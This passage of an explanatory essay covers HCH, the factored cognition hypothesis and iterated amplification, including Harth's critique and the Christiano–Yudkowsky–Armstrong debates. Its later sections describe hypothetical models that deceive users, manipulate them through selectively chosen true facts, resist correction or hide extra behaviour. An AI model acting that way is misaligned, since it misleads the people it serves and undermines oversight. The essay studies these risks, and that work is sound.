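Checking a tree raises a related difficulty. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes a proof about a group of very simple AI agents. Each agent has one letter and works out the next from its own letter and those of its neighbours, much like the workers who follow a Turing machine cell by cell. Checking a single agent completely takes a fixed amount of time, because it can only see a limited number of contexts. But working out whether the whole group is unsafe on a given input is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. This weakens Stuhlmüller's hope that a tree would be easier to trust because people endorse each step. Even if every step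 is acceptable on its own, there may be no practical way to tell what the steps do together.

### HCH and logical induction

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, compared HCH with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements, and those that bet well gain influence. HCH amplifies a fixed person at a fixed moment. However many copies it contains, none of them learns a better way of answering questions, so Demski regards the whole tree as a single moment of thought in a logical inductor. He also notes that a logical inductor provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones, while nobody has a similar guarantee for HCH. One reply described HCH as deliberation and logical induction as trial and error, which works eventually but may favour programs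 that bet well for a while to gain influence and then misuse it. Demski thought people would need a way to improve on HCH because the human in it has a hard job and would have to learn how to approach every question.

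## Whether the workers can find the right subquestions

Hubinger's proofs give the workers a program for each problem. Without one, they have to find subquestions that they can answer and that together lead to a solution. The main argument against the HCH version of the hypothesis is that on hard problems they won't find them, even when good subquestions exist. Rafael Harth gave the most detailed form of this argument in his sequence. It runs roughly as follows:

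1. A worker can solve a hard problem only if she finds a way to split it into parts that she and her helpers can manage.
2. People find good subquestions mainly by working on earlier, worse ones.
3. A worker has time to do this only a few times.
4. Her helpers can't make up for the lack of time, because what they learn reaches her only as text and because choosing the next subquestion is too hard to delegate.
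5. Trying every possible subquestion would take too much work.

If all of this is true, then at some level of difficulty a worker fails even when every reply she gets is perfect, and a bigger tree doesn't help. Few people dispute that we learn what to ask by working on a problem. They disagree mostly about how much helpers can do for a worker who is short of time, and about whether a very large tree could try everything.

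### Easy explanations that nobody finds

Harth models the worker's situation with a cognition space, a pair (S, d). S contains everything that a given person would recognise as a statement, and d gives each statement a difficulty, a positive number for how hard she would find it to verify. A statement can be easy to understand and still have a high difficulty. The claim that we can construct a prime that isn't on any given finite list of primes is an example for someone who has never seen the proof.

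An explanation of a statement s is a list of statements s₁, …, sₙ, plus the statement that together they imply s. For example, to explain why a bathtub holds about half a million dimes, we would list the volume of a dime, the volume of the tub and the share of the space that coins fill, then add that these three figures imply the total. Anyone who accepts the whole explanation, including the added statement, must also accept s. The added statement has its own difficulty, and anyone who doubts it can ask for an explanation of it too.

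Unless a worker in HCH can explain her answer using the replies she received and her own reasoning, she risks passing on something false. Harth compares her to a student meeting a problem for the first time. A professor who knows the answer can choose the clearest of the possible explanations, but the student doesn't yet know which statement she will need to explain.

To show how much this can matter, Harth imagines a worker who looks at 100 explanations picked at random and succeeds if the difficulties of the statements in one of them add up to 100 or less. Suppose the correct answer has 10,000 possible explanations. One consists of two statements of difficulty 1, and each of the others contains a statement of difficulty 10¹⁰⁰. The answer has an easy explanation, but the worker has only a 1% chance of finding it.

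A small tree would be enough here, since she could ask 100 helpers to look at 100 different explanations each. But the number of possible explanations grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten steps and 1,000 possible statements for each, there are 10³⁰. People don't search at random, and the model doesn't include how well they choose where to look, so it proves only that a good explanation can exist without the worker finding it.

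Harth also describes the one task that a worker can't delegate, which is to solve a problem when she can get an instant, correct answer to any slightly easier one. If she can do that however hard the problem is, a deep enough tree can solve anything. But if the task gets harder as the problems do, it eventually becomes too hard for her, and the tree can't solve problems beyond that point.

### Asking and solving by turns

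A person thinking alone also splits up problems, as a tree of workers does. Someone who can't work out 12 × 17 in one step may think of 10 × 17, get 170, think of 2 × 17, get 34, and add the two. Similarly, when choosing a present for a friend, you might first ask "What are her hobbies?" and notice that she would choose better equipment for them than you would. That might lead you to ask "What does she like but know less about than I do?", and perhaps later "What has she complained about recently?"

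Someone who thinks about a problem for a hundred years therefore splits it into subquestions, just as a worker with an hour does. Both can base each new question on all the answers so far, but the first can go through millions of questions, while the worker may have time for sixty. Harth calls this the alternating problem because the worker can switch between asking and solving only a limited number of times.

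The limit matters if later questions are better than earlier ones. A chess player who has studied several lines may notice that the same enemy bishop traps her queen in most of them, and only then ask how to deal with the bishop. In his own work on the sequence, Harth first asked what questions are about and wrote a post on it, then wrote another on a different subproblem. Neither question turned out to be useful, and he says he wouldn't have realised this without writing the posts.

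This evidence comes from introspection, as does much of Harth's case. Harth contrasts his use of mathematics and thinking about thinking with Ought's mainly empirical work. His examples are easy to recognise, but they describe how one person works alone, so a group might still reach the same questions differently.

### A model of progress

Harth gives a simple model of the alternating problem. Each question has a difficulty, and a worker's progress on it is a number that rises with each subquestion. She solves the question when her progress reaches its difficulty. The result depends on how much each answer adds to her progress.

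Each subquestion might cover a fixed fraction c of a problem's difficulty. About 1/c subquestions would then always be enough, so harder problems would need better subquestions but not more of them. Harth rejects this by comparing three problems. The first is an introductory exercise on complex numbers, to write 1/(a + bi) in the form x + yi, and asking how to make the denominator real almost solves it. The second is a harder exercise from the same textbook about "nilpotent" operators, and asking what "nilpotent" means is only a small step. The third is to decide whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which was an open problem when Harth wrote. Asking about the smallest proven gap between primes makes almost no progress on it.

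Harth prefers to say that each answer adds a fraction c of the progress so far, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions. If f(n) is the progress after n questions and f(0) = 1, then

f(n) = f(n − 1) + c·f(n − 1), so f(n) = (1 + c)ⁿ

A worker who asks 60 questions with c = 0.1 reaches 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300. If the long thinker gains only a thousandth as much per question, because she has to work out each answer herself, she reaches 1.0001^(1,000,000), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, after a million questions.

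The size of that number comes from compounding, but the long thinker's advantage doesn't. She also wins if each answer adds a fixed amount:

| What each answer adds | Worker, 60 questions, c = 0.1 | Long thinker, a million questions, c = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| A fraction c of the problem's difficulty | Solves any problem after 10 | Solves any problem after 10,000 |
| A fixed amount c | Reaches 7 | Reaches 101 |
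| A fraction c of the progress so far | Reaches about 300 | Reaches about 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

With compounding, the long thinker catches up with the worker after about 57,000 questions, or about 160 hours at ten seconds per question. She then needs only to keep going, although a real person might run out of ideas or forget what she had learned. Harth accepts that progress on real problems comes in jumps and that the model is a rough approximation.

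A more doubtful assumption is that a reply is worth the same to the worker however many people produced it. Even if a billion people worked on a reply, it raises her progress in the model by only a tenth. If each reply multiplied her progress by about 5.3 instead of 1.1, her 60 questions would take her as far as the long thinker's million. Harth has reason to doubt that a reply can be worth that much to someone who barely understands the problem, since she won't know what to ask for. But this is a claim about people, and the model simply assumes it.

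The model also has every worker start from nothing. Ought considered a chain of workers who each leave notes for the next, which would avoid the limit on alternation if the notes preserved enough. Suppose each worker's notes preserve only a tenth of their progress. The first worker reaches about 300 and passes on 30, the next reaches about 9,000 and passes on 900, and the twenty-ninth overtakes the long thinker after a total of 29 hours of work. If the notes preserve less than about one part in 300, each worker might as well start from nothing.

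A constant tenth is too generous, because the notes must be short enough to read. If an hour's reading can never raise a newcomer's progress above 1,000, nobody in the chain gets past about 300,000. So the model's pessimistic conclusion depends less on exponential growth than on the limits of what text can convey, which restrict both how much one reply can help and how much understanding a worker can take over from someone else.

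### What gets lost in text

Harth calls this the translation problem. Each worker has to write down what they learned, and the next worker has to understand it from the text. If a team of helpers spends 1,000 hours on a question, the person who asked it has only read their reply, not thought about the question for 1,000 hours herself.

Some conclusions lose little when summarised. Someone who studies a chess position for an hour picks up many small insights that are hard to summarise. But if she asks a helper whether to move the bishop to a certain square, and her opponent could then win easily, "That move is terrible" may be all she needs. In an earlier post, Harth suggests that something is a subproblem when the part of its solution that matters for the whole is short. Large software projects depend on this too, since one team can use another team's code without knowing how it works.

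It is hard to know in advance which part will matter. Suppose a worker asks a helper one question, and the helper asks someone else another. The second answer may matter more to the whole problem than the first, but the helper doesn't know this and leaves it out. Harth believes that a concept central to his sequence began as a footnote. A helper asked only for the main text would have had no reason to mention it.

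A commenter on the sequence compared the helpers to people who come to a meeting, present a report and leave. In an ordinary meeting, someone may sit silently for an hour, then speak up as soon as a colleague suggests an idea that she tried last week without success. The commenter thought a single mind works like this too, with many small pieces of knowledge that go unused until something makes them relevant.

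In strong HCH, helpers remain available after they report. A worker can go back to the person who wrote a report, or give someone else a pointer to him. Harth agrees that this deals with missing context and regrets not having given strong HCH more attention, but he thinks it doesn't solve the other difficulties. It may not fully solve the problem of missing context either. The helper who tried the idea last week can now answer questions about it, but he doesn't hear the discussion, so someone has to think to ask him.

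Vaniver, who had defended HCH against the charge that its recursion never ends, raised a more conditional objection in a discussion about time limits. Workers are usually limited to ten minutes, Vaniver wrote, because it is much easier to collect a billion examples of people thinking for ten minutes than for 1,000 days. But workers need enough time to do more than take in the context and write it out again. If people naturally think in something like short, separate tasks, a chain of ten-minute workers should behave much like one person who thinks for 1,000 days. If they don't, and writing down one's state of mind takes a lot of effort, the two could behave very differently.

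The person who asked the question imagined a model that simulates a brain step by step, so that simulating 1,000 days would only take more steps of the same kind. Vaniver answered that long thought may lead to states of mind that never occur in the first ten minutes. Long multiplication repeats the steps of short multiplication, so practice on small numbers carries over to large ones. Nobody knows whether a year's work on a hard problem also repeats the steps of shorter work, and Harth's examples suggest that it often doesn't.

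### An exercise halfway through a textbook

The harder textbook exercise among Harth's three problems shows what the loss of skill would mean. The exercise is to prove that T² + T + I is never nilpotent if T is a linear operator on a seven-dimensional real space. T is a certain simple kind of rule that turns any list of seven numbers into another such list, and I leaves every list unchanged. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every list into zeros.

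The proof is short. Because seven is odd, there is some list v, not all zeros, that T multiplies by a number λ. So T² + T + I multiplies v by λ² + λ + 1. This equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, which is always positive, so applying T² + T + I to v repeatedly never gives all zeros.

A student who has read the earlier chapters will probably think to look for such a v, because she has seen many proofs that begin this way. A worker who has never studied the subject can look up what "nilpotent" means and still have no idea where to start. She may also think the number seven is important, when all that matters is that it is odd.

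A tree could get past this point by searching the book. The first worker can't know that oddness is the key, but she can ask helpers to list each feature of the problem and look for theorems that mention it. One of them would find the theorem that every operator on a real space of odd dimension has a list like v. Others could try each theorem they found. This replaces the student's sense of what is relevant with a lot of reading, and it works because the book has a limited number of theorems. It would work less well if the exercise needed a trick that isn't in the book.

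Harth's *Intuition* gives a general account of what the student has that the worker lacks. Some mental operations seem to the person thinking to happen in one step. She catches a ball or sees the answer to a small sum without knowing how. Harth calls these cognitive primitives, adapting another researcher's phrase. A chess professional has primitives for judging a position at a glance, while a beginner has to work through it in smaller steps.

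A tree can't split a primitive, because nobody can see how it works. The workers must therefore use the primitives they have or acquire new ones, and acquiring a powerful one usually takes talent and long experience. Choosing experts as workers gives the tree better primitives to start with, but Harth thinks the tree still can't add much to them while it runs.

That is a serious limit if some problem can be solved only with a skill that nobody has yet, but less serious if a slow, explicit method can replace the skill. The tree might need hours to work out what the student sees in one glance at the exercise, but it has that much time. Harth's account explains why the workers will be slow and clumsy at unfamiliar mathematics, but not how often such a method exists.

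### Ramanujan's practice

In an interview quoted in *Intuition*, Rohin Shah gave Ramanujan as a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Ramanujan seemed to get answers in flashes, which don't look like something a tree could split into subquestions. Alex Zhu made the same case about HCH in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, using the puzzle about the numbered houses.

*Intuition* argues that flashes of intuition are nothing special. According to the post, we credit intuition with a result when we can't explain it afterwards. Someone may feel at once that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. She will then cite the proof and not her intuition, although the proof wasn't what convinced her. On this view, the steps of nearly all thought are hidden, and Ramanujan was unusual because his hidden steps took him further than most people could have got with a month to spend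 on the problem.

A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* pointed out how he could have got there. The puzzle requires x² = n(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of houses and x is the house in between. Multiplying both sides by 8 and rearranging gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, X² − 2Y² = 1, and the standard way to solve it uses the continued fraction for √2. Cutting off that fraction at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every other one, starting with 3/2, gives a solution with the numerator as X and the denominator as Y. For 577/408, X = 577 and Y = 408, so n = 288 and x = 204.

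The commenter thought that an experienced mathematician could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute, and that the next step, to continued fractions, is immediate. Ramanujan had worked with continued fractions for years. The comment also quotes a report on Bruce Berndt, who proved the thousands of theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and was convinced that none of them had just "come to" him. Ramanujan had written down that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways before he came to Cambridge, so in Berndt's view he didn't think of his famous remark on the spot.

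This makes the puzzle look much easier for a tree. One worker can rearrange the equation, another can look up what kind of equation it is, and a third can apply the textbook method. But the point about practice still holds. If Ramanujan's speed came from thousands of hours with one kind of mathematics, a worker with fifteen minutes can't get that practice. And there was no textbook method for many of his other results.

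### A puzzle solved after a night's sleep

People sometimes struggle with a puzzle all evening and see the answer the next morning. If the brain keeps working on the puzzle overnight, that is another kind of progress that never appears in a written record, and a worker who leaves after fifteen minutes would lose all of it.

Nautilus' *There Is No Such Thing as Unconscious Thought* offers a different explanation, using pictures that look like random blotches until an object, such as a Dalmatian, suddenly appears. The viewer has no sense of getting closer beforehand. The brain tries ways of organising the blotches, one after another, until one works. If you saw the picture for only a few seconds each week, you would still suddenly see the dog one week, without having unconsciously worked on it between viewings.

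If that is right, sleep helps by giving people a fresh look, and a tree can easily provide fresh looks. Suppose each new worker has a 1% chance of seeing the answer. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 workers sees it is about 95%. But copies of the same person, shown the same page, may all miss it in the same way, so it would help to give them different descriptions of the puzzle.

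It also means that Harth's growth model doesn't describe this kind of problem, because a viewer is no closer to the answer after a hundred failed looks than after one. The model applies better to puzzles where the evening's failures matter, for instance because they rule out the obvious approaches. A fresh worker will try those approaches again unless someone tells her not to.

Harth takes the experience of being stuck as evidence against the hypothesis. If people could always split a problem further, he argues, they would never get stuck, since they could work on a subproblem instead. When he is stuck, he wants his brain to suggest another angle rather than solve a subproblem. He concludes that choosing the subproblems is a large part of thinking, perhaps most of it, and that this part mostly can't be split up. But being stuck may also come from having one brain with one set of habits. People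 who are stuck often ask a colleague, whose first thought may be the missing angle.

### Asking how to ask

The obvious reply to the alternating problem is to delegate the choice of subquestions too. In Ought's 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller called this kind of reasoning in some ways the most important of his examples. A worker first asks the meta-question "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then asks for the result of applying the approach she is given. With a bigger budget, the approach may change completely. She can also put more of the budget into asking how best to look for an approach.

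Harth doesn't see why HCH should be able to answer the meta-question. If good subquestions come from the answers to earlier ones, nobody can find them by thinking about subquestions alone, and finding the perfect ones should be about as hard as solving the problem. A worker can ask how to approach a problem before she knows anything about it, but halfway through she needs to ask how to go on given everything she has found out, which may not fit in the question. Harth adds that such a question is hardly an independent task, and factored cognition is supposed to consist of independent tasks.

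His argument about timing is the more convincing one. His other argument leaves out the fact that helpers who receive a meta-question can try some subquestions as well as think about them. Suppose the first worker on Harth's own project had asked which subproblems were worth writing about. One group of helpers could have written the post on what questions are about, another group could have written the post on the other subproblem, and both groups could have reported that their posts led nowhere. The worker would have received a reply of a sentence or two and learned in a minute what took Harth weeks or months.

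Those groups also have to alternate between asking and solving, and each member has as little time as she does. So the method works only if each round produces a short statement that the next round can build on, such as "This approach fails because the question isn't coherent." If what a person learns from a failed attempt is a feel for the problem that they can't put into words, the next round starts without it. Whether meta-questions can make the tree work therefore also depends on the translation problem.

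Like any other subquestion, the meta-question also has to be smaller than the question it came from, or the asking never ends.

### Trying everything

Harth's conclusion that a tree of this kind wouldn't be superintelligent assumes that the workers don't use brute force. In principle, HCH could try every possible set of subquestions and find the good ones without anyone having to think of them.

Shah, who summarised the sequence for a newsletter, agreed with most of it but saw no reason to exclude brute force. Iterated amplification is meant to approximate a tree of perhaps 10³⁰ people. At that size, or even with a billion people, he didn't expect the reasoning to resemble an individual's. Methods that would be hopeless for one person become much more practical, so he didn't find the arguments against HCH convincing.

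Harth accepts that literal HCH could search through all decompositions, but replies that nobody will ever run it. Developers would instead train a model to give the same answers as the tree, and the model can do so only if those answers can be computed with far less computation. If the tree found its answer by trying 10³⁰ possibilities and there is no shortcut, a model that replies in seconds can't find that answer.

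They are partly talking about different claims. The general hypothesis requires only that some finite budget is enough, so a brute-force solution satisfies it. For a claim about what a trained model could learn, the size of the budget matters, and Harth is right that we can't assume a shortcut. But a tree's use of brute force doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. A tree might check every case of a problem that a quick formula could solve, as the 451 helpers did with Ramanujan's houses, and a model could learn the formula.

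Even 10³⁰ people can't search very far without some judgement. With 1,000 options at each step, they can look at every explanation with ten steps, but eleven steps would take 1,000 times as many people. If workers can reliably keep the best ten of every 1,000 options, they need to examine only about 1.1 trillion options to cover ten steps. Doing this well takes a sense of which ideas are promising, a skill people acquire through practice.

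The workers also have to recognise the right explanation. In Harth's example with 10,000 candidates, they can do this by adding up the difficulties. A real search has no such simple test, so Christiano's worry about persuasive but wrong answers applies here too.

### The evidence from companies

John Wentworth came to a similar conclusion without a model. In a 2022 post that he described as an uncharitable rant, warning that his considered opinion was usually kinder, he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He suggested that only people who had never worked in a company with more than a dozen employees could expect it to work. He argued that businesses are bad at splitting up intellectual work, even though they have strong reasons to do it well. He accepted that some tasks, such as those on a production line, split easily. But a plan for aligning AI has to split a great many problems, and a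 single one that people can't split could ruin it.

Defenders of HCH reply that its workers have no office politics because they all want the same thing. Wentworth doubts that politics is the main problem, since most people in real bureaucracies are trying to help. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people where nearly everyone seemed to share the same aims, but coordination was still difficult.

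Wei Dai, although a sceptic about HCH himself, thought Wentworth was too confident. Economists explain the inefficiencies of firms mostly by the different interests of the people in them. Dai argued that if everyone had the same interests, most of the inefficiencies in those theories would disappear. He asked why shared aims, together with HCH's unlimited free labour, wouldn't be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations.

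Another participant answered with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could take risks if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiation stopped. It had taken so long because it was hard to find out how much each activity mattered to other people, not because anyone was cheating. Wei Dai replied that finding this out only takes a lot of work, and that HCH can do as much work as needed.

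Shah also noted that the workers, unlike those in real bureaucracies, are copies of one person or one model, so an elaborate way of working together need only be designed once for all of them to follow it. He imagined a group of copies of himself would do far better than he would alone, if they had time to get used to such a system. Wentworth accepted the point about shared methods but wanted to see people test it. He thought a small team of his own copies would do well too, largely because they wouldn't use very many copies.

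An engineer in the same discussion gave the example that bears most directly on Harth's argument. Ten people can design a better device than one, he wrote, but only if they keep explaining things to each other until each understands much of the whole. Replacing them with 100 people who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project. He had often found that the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, or that a problem with a chip disappeared once someone realised the users needed something slightly different. A person who knew only about lasers would not have thought of either solution.

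Different interests don't explain this case, and free labour doesn't obviously fix it. The laser specialist could ask 1,000 helpers whether some change elsewhere would make his problem disappear, and good instructions might require this every time. But the helpers would need to know the rest of the design well enough to recognise such a change, and someone would have to weigh its effects on everything else. That is possible with a written specification that people can search by following pointers. Engineers have long had such documents, though, and the teams in his account still needed to talk.

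Companies differ from HCH in too many ways for their failures to refute it. But those failures give us reason to expect that splitting up work will often fail because people lack a shared understanding, even when they are willing. A defence of HCH should therefore explain how its workers would manage without that understanding.

### Harth's prediction

Harth ended by predicting, with 85% confidence, that Ought would never show a tree like strong HCH doing the equivalent of a textbook's hardest exercise with workers who were new to the subject and had at most thirty minutes each. Before writing the sequence, he would have put the chance at 50% to 60%.

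Ought never published such a demonstration, so the prediction came true. But Ought had turned to language-model tools by 2022, and that change of plan was enough to produce the same result. Ought's earlier trials with people didn't come close to the test that Harth had described.

Shah hadn't expected a success either. When Harth asked him, he said he didn't think a small number of people could solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks, and he doubted that Ought thought so. Ought had discussed ways to imitate much larger trees from early on, such as reusing earlier answers or automating some of the splitting. He thought Ought chose very hard tasks because a success would help make a case for safety, and a failure wouldn't show that factored cognition was impossible. He agreed with Harth that iterated amplification might work even if nobody could ever carry out the textbook test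 with human workers.

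## What iterated amplification needs to be true

The factored cognition hypothesis is one of several premises behind iterated amplification, and it could be true even if the method turned out to be unsafe or impossible.

### The training loop

Iterated amplification starts with an untrained model, model 0. A person answers questions with copies of model 0 as helpers, but their help is useless, so the person does the work alone. Model 1 learns to give the person's answers. In each later round, the person answers questions with the help of copies of the latest model, model k, and model k + 1 learns to give those answers. If each model learns perfectly, model 1 answers like a person working alone, model 2 like a person whose helpers each work alone, and model k like HCH of depth k.

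In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, her summary of the method, Ajeya Cotra writes the loop as a single repeated line, where H is the person and A is the current model:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Cotra imagines training a personal assistant this way. The person asks one copy of the assistant to find a time for the client's weekly meeting, another to order lunch and a third to balance the budget, then combines the results. She compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. Its network suggests moves, a search looks ahead from them to find better ones, and the network learns to suggest those better moves directly. But a personal assistant doesn't win or lose, so the only standard is how the person asks questions and combines the replies.

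### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model could learn without an outside measure of success. They used a short program as the expert that supplied the decompositions. Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to include feedback from real people.

One of the five tasks is like following slips of paper between 64 numbered boxes. Each box contains a slip with the number of a box, and no two slips are the same. A typical question is which box you reach if you start at box 7 and follow the slips 50 times. The expert asks the model where the first 25 steps lead, and then where 25 more steps lead from there. For 25 steps, the expert asks about 12 and then another 12, and looks up the last slip itself. The expert can follow two or three slips without help. Once the model has learned to do that, the expert can use the model to answer questions of up to 7 steps.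 As the model learns each longer range, the limit rises to 15, 31 and then 63.

The other tasks were to evaluate a variable from a list of definitions, to add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, to find the distance between two points in a network, and to find the label that belongs to a group of linked points. Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The expert answered some questions with copies of the model, and the software recorded its subquestions and answers.
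2. A second model learned from these records to predict what the expert would do.
3. The second model took the expert's place and answered many more questions with copies of the main model.
4. The main model learned to give those answers directly.

The second model greatly reduced how often the expert was needed. Each task took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The main model learned all five tasks. At worst, it learned modestly more slowly than with ordinary training, and it used about twice the computation per question. Christiano and colleagues counted this as a success because the method is meant for tasks where nobody can supply the correct answers.

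The network task is an exception to the rule that subquestions should get smaller. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, the expert asks the model the same question. It then gets a second suggestion by asking the model again or picking a random neighbour of x. It checks that both suggestions are neighbours of x, asks about their distances to y, and returns the closer one. Even a model that starts by guessing can improve, because the answers it learns from are a little better than its own. So a circular question can be harmless if the expert can test the reply and has another source of suggestions.

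Accuracy slipped with depth. The model was always less accurate than the system it was imitating. At each new depth, that system was slightly less accurate than the model was one level down, because it needed several correct replies at once.

These experiments used ready-made decompositions, so they assumed the hypothesis for the five tasks and tested the rest of the loop. They are good evidence that a model can learn from a target that changes as the model improves. The training questions also had to include every kind of subquestion that the expert might ask. This was easy for toy tasks, but a developer training a model to judge transit plans would have to include questions about building costs, passenger forecasts, interest rates and whatever else the expert might ask.

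### The safety argument as an induction

The argument for safety has the form of a proof by induction. Model 1 copies a well-meaning person, so it is aligned. If model k is aligned, then so is the person working with copies of it, and so is model k + 1, which copies the two together. A parallel argument says that each model is more capable than the last. Together they need five premises:

| Premise | Relation to the hypothesis | What happens if only this premise fails |
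|---|---|---|
| The person with helpers does better than the helpers | This is the hypothesis, taken one level at a time | The models stop improving but remain safe |
| The combination stays aligned | Presupposes it, because the work has to divide into steps that people understand | The models become capable and pursue aims that no worker has |
| Distillation preserves ability and alignment | Independent, since it is about machine learning | The model loses abilities, or behaves well only on questions like those in training |
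| A learnable model can stand in for an exponentially large tree | Presupposes that the tree is worth imitating | The deeper trees would give good answers, but no model can reproduce them |
| Errors do not build up | Mostly independent, since training adds errors of its own | Later models become unreliable, however well people split up the questions |

Christiano and colleagues point out that the extra copies only have to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the next model has something to learn. The copies don't have to be efficient or work at the same time, and there are no conflicts of interest between them to manage.

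The improvements also have to continue without shrinking too quickly. If every round made the model 10% better on some scale, it would be more than ten times better after 25 rounds. If the gain halved each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, every round would still help, but the model would never become more than about 21% better than it was originally. Distillation can also cancel the gain. With these shrinking gains, a model that lost 5% of its ability each time it learned from the amplified system would get worse from the second round onward.

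Cotra's version of the premise is that some people are above a threshold of general ability, and that anyone above it could eventually solve any problem an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given enough time, memory and assistants as intelligent as themselves. This is a much stronger claim than that assistants are useful. It is close to the strongest form of the hypothesis, which Ought doubted from the start.

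The method also needs the tree's answers not to get worse as the tree deepens, whereas the general template for the hypothesis allows them to get worse before they get better. With perfect distillation, a temporary decline would be harmless, because the models would keep copying deeper trees until the answers improved. In practice, a developer who sees the models getting worse will probably stop. Christiano also wants each amplified system to supervise the model that learns from it, which is difficult if the model is more capable than the system.

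Harth thinks people often misunderstand why iterated amplification splits up questions. The splitting is there for alignment, because it keeps each judgement small enough for a person to make. A developer who only wanted a more capable model could more simply leave the person out and make the process more like AlphaGo Zero. So it would be wrong to reject iterated amplification just because other methods make models smarter faster. It has to offer enough capability from a training signal that people can trust.

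### Aligned parts and the whole

MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, published a list of Yudkowsky's objections with Christiano's replies. The first objection was that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. Yudkowsky used the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. In Yudkowsky's view, the whole system can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, but the man can't use it to order the food he likes because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, good people who each carry out one step of a computation they don't understand have no way to make its results good.

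Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine copies of someone who starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. He asked how these copies could invent a calculus-based technique for training neural networks. He could see them doing it only by running a program that none of them understood, and then they couldn't tell whether the program was using the technique for good or ill.

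Christiano agreed that aligned parts aren't enough. He argues that a system becomes misaligned when something in it searches for results that people wouldn't want. He hopes to start with agents that do no such searching, and to combine them in ways that add capability without adding a harmful search. He described the disagreement as one about how far thinking can be split up, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. The premise that the combination stays aligned while solving hard problems therefore depends on a demanding form of the hypothesis, in which those problems can be solved in steps whose purpose people understand.

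In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes how a group could go wrong even if every member means well. A worker asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. She then asks which behaviour would be best according to that description. Both questions sound sensible, but the second starts a search for whatever behaviour scores highest on a description that may be slightly wrong, and that behaviour might involve deceiving the user or preventing them from changing their mind. Christiano thinks that to avoid this, the worker needs not only good sense but also knowledge of which kinds of search can lead to such results. He considers working that out an important open problem.

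A subtree's replies can also harm the person who reads them. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. Suppose the person gives several copies of a model the same task and stops as soon as one produces a plan she likes. The next model learns to produce plans she likes quickly. After a few more rounds, the models may be extremely good at winning her approval, and the helpers she might use to discover this have the same fault. The models can influence her without lying, because they write the summaries she relies on and can choose which true facts to include.

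Armstrong also questions what "aligned" means in the induction. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can only filter spam, but that is little evidence of what it would do if it could also send messages. Similarly, model k may be aligned on the tasks it has done, with the options it had, but model k + 1 will get harder tasks and more options. A commenter on a related post of his gave the example of an AI system that uses one watt of power and needs ten times as much after each improvement. Nobody would notice a problem in the first few rounds, but after ten rounds the system would use ten gigawatts.

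In reply to Armstrong, Christiano confirmed that he means something stronger by "aligned". An aligned model avoids harmful actions and also judges more capable models in a way that makes them aligned in this same sense. This definition makes the induction valid, but it also makes the first step harder, because people have to be confident that model 1 will judge its successors well and that those successors will do the same for theirs. Armstrong found this far less intuitive than the idea that a nice model can check whether the next one is nice.

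Christiano's hope depends on corrigibility. A commenter on Armstrong's critique thought corrigibility might be easier to learn than the user's values. A model that is slightly wrong about how to help will still ask the user, whereas one with slightly wrong values has a reason to resist correction. The commenter also warned that this advantage might disappear under closer examination.

### Learning the answers without learning something else

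A perfect copy of a good person would be as good as the original, and Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting part of Christiano's plan. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a great player of the past than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from that player's.

Whether an imperfect copy of a person is safe depends on how it differs from the person. A slightly less intelligent copy would probably be safe, but one that merely seems the same to human judges could differ in any way they can't detect. For example, if someone asks a model for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, they can easily test whether the program solves them. It is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send phone signals.

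Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He wanted the amplified system to examine the model during training, with some access to the model's internal workings. Developers would also search for situations in which the model might behave badly, or for proof that none exist. He considered both problems hard but not hopeless.

This plan makes distillation depend on the hypothesis, as well as on whether a model can be trained to copy a system faithfully. The person can reliably check what the new model has learned only if the helpers make the person more capable than that model.

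The way the model learns also matters. In the 2018 experiments, it learned to predict the amplified system's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead involve training the model to make attempts that the amplified system scores highly. A commenter on Cotra's summary considered training on predictions safe and training on scores unsafe.

### A tree of 10³⁰ workers

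The same commenter noted that if every person consults two copies of the latest model, model n imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. For a tree of 100 levels, this comes to

2¹⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰ people

Model 1 already imitates one person working alone, so the tree needs only 99 more rounds if distillation is perfect. If each round uses a million training questions, and one person (or a model of her) and two helpers work on each question, those rounds involve about 300 million pieces of work. Shah guessed that imperfect distillation might multiply the number of rounds by about 100, to roughly 10,000, which he still thought reasonable.

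Even with few rounds, a model needs a shortcut to the answers that 10³⁰ people would reach, and some problems have no such shortcut.

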